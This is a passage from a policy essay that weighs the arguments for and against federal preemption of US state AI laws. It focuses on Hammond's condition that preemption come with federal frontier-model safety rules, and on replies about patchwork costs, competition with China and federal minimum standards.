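Hammond might still welcome the accord as policy, since he had proposed voluntary audits himself, though not as a substitute for state law.

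The administration has also shown that it can restrict a model without a frontier-safety statute. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock takes no firm position on whether the decision was wise, but he objects that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. An order like that can stop one model, but it sets no requirements for other developers to meet before they release theirs.

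## Who shares Hammond's condition, and how strong are the objections?

None of the people below appears to have responded to Hammond by name, including Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association and Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, who testified alongside him in September 2025. The replies given here on his behalf are therefore either inferences from his testimony or other people's arguments against the same objections.

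### Others who wanted federal rules first

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, took a similar position in a New York Times article on 5 June 2025, which Edwards (2025) reported in *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He opposed the ten-year moratorium as far too long because he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. He also objected that it came with no plan for federal action, warning of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop" (quoted in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*). He wanted the government to work with AI companies on a national transparency standard instead.

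Amodei explained the reasoning in a later essay. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, and lawmakers would use that evidence to write precise rules once the risks became clearer. Anthropic backed the California, New York and Illinois laws on the same grounds. But by June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, and he called for binding regulation that went beyond transparency. A federal standard that satisfied him in 2025 would have looked too weak to him a year later, which is a problem for anyone who offers to trade state laws for one.

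Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, set a condition very close to the one attributed to Hammond. Its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) objected that the moratorium would remove state safeguards without offering federal alternatives. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts narrow preemption if it comes with a strong federal framework. It also wants independent checks that developers follow the rules and that particular systems are safe. ARI would have the government do these checks at first because there is no private market for them yet. The House draft might not satisfy ARI because it relies on licensed private auditors from the start.

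The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) focuses more on timing. Congress can preempt state laws with a single sentence, but a working federal regime takes years to build, so states could lose their laws before the replacement is working. The institute also notes that experts have no agreed way to measure some of the main dangers, including loss of control, so a bill could contain frontier-safety rules that nobody can yet apply.

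Among conservatives, Senator Blackburn set the clearest condition, but hers concerned children and privacy. *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI*, a 2025 opinion article in RealClearMarkets, comes closer to Hammond's position, saying that preemption would have been easier to understand if Congress had been on the way to considering a framework. Other Republicans objected to preemption itself. According to *Friendly Fire*, in the newsletter nomadsvagabonds, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis called it "federal government overreach", and a federal safety standard would not remove that objection.

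### A colleague who wanted the moratorium back

Hammond's think tank, FAI, was divided. Reynold Schweickhardt, a non-resident senior fellow there who works on modernising Congress, called the moratorium one of the most promising pro-innovation policies in years. Soon after the Senate removed it, he urged Congress in Townhall's *When Will Congress Support Trump's AI Agenda?* to bring it back after the summer recess.

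Schweickhardt wanted federal legislation on child safety and criminal uses of deepfakes, but he did not ask for any rules on frontier models. He cited California's attempt to regulate the developers of such models as an example of state overreach. Dean Ball took a third position, proposing limited preemption together with federal disclosure rules. An argument about preemption published under FAI's name therefore doesn't show what Hammond thinks. Schweickhardt's main arguments were the cost of a patchwork of state laws and competition with China, both of which other critics develop more fully.

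### How large is the patchwork?

Fabrizio's association represents more than 1,200 companies, and she said over 80 percent of them are startups or small and medium-sized businesses. She told the subcommittee that they could not cope with "a thousand different potential laws", according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript.

Only about 11 percent of the more than 1,000 state AI bills from 2025 passed, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, which itself argues against state regulation. Turner Lee gave a similar count at the hearing, saying that 38 states had enacted over a hundred measures since January. Even that total overstates what a company must do, because some state laws only set up working groups to study AI. But laws accumulate. Schweickhardt counted more than 75 enacted in 2024, which would bring the two-year total to at least 175.

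Laws can also differ without conflicting. Kristin O'Donoghue of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (2025) that she knew of no clear case where obeying one state's AI law meant breaking another's. Colorado and Utah, for instance, require different disclosures, so a company needs a separate process for each. She considers this manageable for a large company but relatively expensive for a startup.

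The frontier-model laws enacted since then look compatible too, at least on deadlines, because a developer that reports an incident to both states within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day limit.

In *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* (2025), published by the Washington Legal Foundation, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics tried to estimate the cost of differing state AI laws. He argues that compliance costs are mostly fixed, so a startup needs much the same legal analysis as a large corporation. He cites a projection that differing state privacy laws would cost $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses.

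That projection is about privacy laws, and Stout gives no equivalent figure for AI laws. Experience with privacy laws has also been less alarming than the projection suggests. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* reports that Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said in 2025 that the privacy patchwork had become "manageable" because the states had adopted similar concepts. He still expected a patchwork of frontier-model rules to be very damaging, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with a common core, the kind of similarity he said had made the privacy laws manageable.

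Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, gives the best reply on cost, although he opposes preemption altogether. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he argues that laws like California's apply to a few of the best-funded companies in the world, for which the cost is a "rounding error". He has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation.

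His reply works well for frontier-model laws but less well for other state AI laws. Hammond's condition would make small companies wait for relief from state laws on hiring software or chatbots until Congress had passed safety rules for developers like OpenAI. If Stout is right about fixed costs, they would pay for a delay unrelated to their own products.

### Should one state set the rules for everyone?

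Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that even if no two state laws conflict, a company that sells one product nationwide will build it to satisfy the strictest large state. A state that prefers lighter rules then cannot try them. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), delivered the day after Hammond's hearing, Thierer counted almost 50 AI measures pending in California and more than 130 in New York.

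He also showed that the concern extended beyond industry and Republicans, citing Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had endorsed a moratorium even though his state had passed a broad AI law. But Colorado's legislators had already voted to delay that law because of its costs and confusing provisions, so a state can correct its own mistake without Congress.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas applied the argument to frontier models at the same hearing. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he pointed out that developers cannot afford 50 different training runs, which may each last several months. A change made for one state would therefore change the model for everyone.

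The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), letting California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions even though the ban affected farmers in other states. Frazier thinks AI is different because "a pig is a pig", whereas training a model to meet a state's rules produces a different model. The newsletter nomadsvagabonds doubts that courts will agree. It argues that if the Constitution did not protect Iowa's farmers from California's preferences, it probably won't protect OpenAI from transparency rules.

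Frazier's point about training would be strong against a state law that required developers to train their models a certain way. But a company can meet the main disclosure and audit duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws without training a second model.

Frazier and Thierer agree with Hammond on much. Thierer would have CAISI oversee the safety of frontier models, partly because state officials lack access to classified intelligence, and he is open to light federal transparency rules. Frazier considers frontier models exclusively a national matter. They differ from Hammond's condition on the order of events, because Frazier holds that states gain no right to act just because Congress hasn't.

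His own example makes that position hard to defend. He warns that AI has made biological weapons easier to create and that defences have not kept up. If so, it is risky to have no frontier rules while Congress decides. Amodei's objection to losing both state and federal rules applies here. nomadsvagabonds adds that most people in AI safety would also prefer a coherent federal framework, but that the choice in 2025 was "state standards versus federal nothing".

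### Competition with China

Fabrizio, Thierer and Schweickhardt argue that state laws could make America lose its lead over China. At Hammond's hearing, chairwoman Nancy Mace said China has no guardrails, and Fabrizio agreed. But according to a reply to Frazier and Thierer published by the New York State Senate, China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and is catching up anyway.

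Hammond replied more directly in testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee, although nobody had asked him about state laws. He said that competing at the frontier of AI takes data, talent, computing power and energy. He considered the United States and China roughly equal on talent and thought China might have an advantage in data because it lacks privacy laws. He therefore believed hardware and energy would decide the contest. China had added more than 400 gigawatts to its grid in the previous year, while he put America's net addition at about zero. He expected China to overtake the United States within years if there were no export controls on advanced chips.

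By that account, a law requiring a developer to publish a safety framework has little effect on the race, because it doesn't limit access to chips or electricity. A much stricter state law, such as one that delayed training by many months, could still matter. O'Donoghue accepts that states could pass laws that harm American competitiveness, but in June 2025 she knew of none that had done so or were about to.

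### Would a pause have given Congress time?

Stout uses the idea of "option value" to support Fabrizio's call for a pause. Stout argues that if a mistake would be harmful and hard to undo, and better information is coming, waiting can be worthwhile even if it delays some good rules.

His precedent is a 2004 law that restricted the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing new safety rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. The industry then grew substantially. But that law restrained a federal agency and did not stop the states from acting. The people it left at risk had also chosen to fly, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm people who had never used AI.

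Waiting is also useful only if the government learns something in the meantime. Stout wants federal agencies to gather information during the pause, but under a moratorium alone developers could decide what to tell them. Amodei's case for transparency addresses this problem well, because mandatory disclosure gives lawmakers the evidence that Stout wants them to wait for. Disclosure also fits Hammond's wish for officials to know what is coming. O'Donoghue reverses Fabrizio's argument, saying that letting the states experiment is what gives Congress time.

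Some supporters of preemption have since accepted that they will have to make concessions to get it. The foundation that published Stout's defence of the moratorium ran a commentary in June 2026 concluding that preemption would require bipartisan compromise (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had opposed the moratorium, welcomed the White House's 2026 outline partly because the administration recognised that Congress must set its own policy if it bans states from doing so.

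### A federal minimum that states may exceed

Weinberg opposes giving up any state powers in exchange for federal rules. He wants Congress to set minimum standards for the risks it is best placed to handle, such as national security and threats to human survival, and to let states go further. He was responding to the House draft, which would preempt state laws for three years, and he thinks it should not preempt them at all.

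Hammond argues in part that several legislatures working at once will find ideas that one would miss. The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, supports this argument. It made sharing real or computer-generated intimate images without consent a federal crime. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating*, dozens of states had debated and enacted similar laws over the previous five years, which helped the federal bill.

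Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier also value state experiments. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), they argue that states can act faster than Congress and adapt rules to local needs. They say the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation. But Thierer lists food and drug safety among the fields in which Congress has overridden state rules, which weakens the comparison. Sanders and Schneier's point about speed is harder to answer, though local needs matter less for frontier models, whose worst dangers would cross state lines.

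Turner Lee told the subcommittee that a national policy limiting the states would be premature. She is much more sceptical than Hammond about human-level AI and worries more about fraud and discrimination. She would therefore gain little from trading the state laws she values for frontier-safety rules. The best reply is to preempt only what the federal rules cover, as Charlie Bullock proposed, which would leave most of those laws in place.

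The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as a working example of a federal minimum, since it sets baseline standards and lets states adopt stronger ones. But the act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, though California can get permission to do so and other states may copy its rules. A frontier model resembles a car more than a local factory, because one company usually makes the same product for the whole country.

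A federal minimum also gives AI companies little reason to support a federal law. They would take on federal duties and still have to comply with the strictest state's laws. Hammond's exchange would give them relief from state laws. This reply is an inference from his condition, and it matters only if Congress needs the industry's support. Voters may not insist on a single regulator. O'Donoghue cites polling in which 73 percent of respondents wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

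The greatest advantage of a federal minimum is that states could act as soon as the federal rules became too weak. Under the House draft, they would have to wait for preemption to expire.
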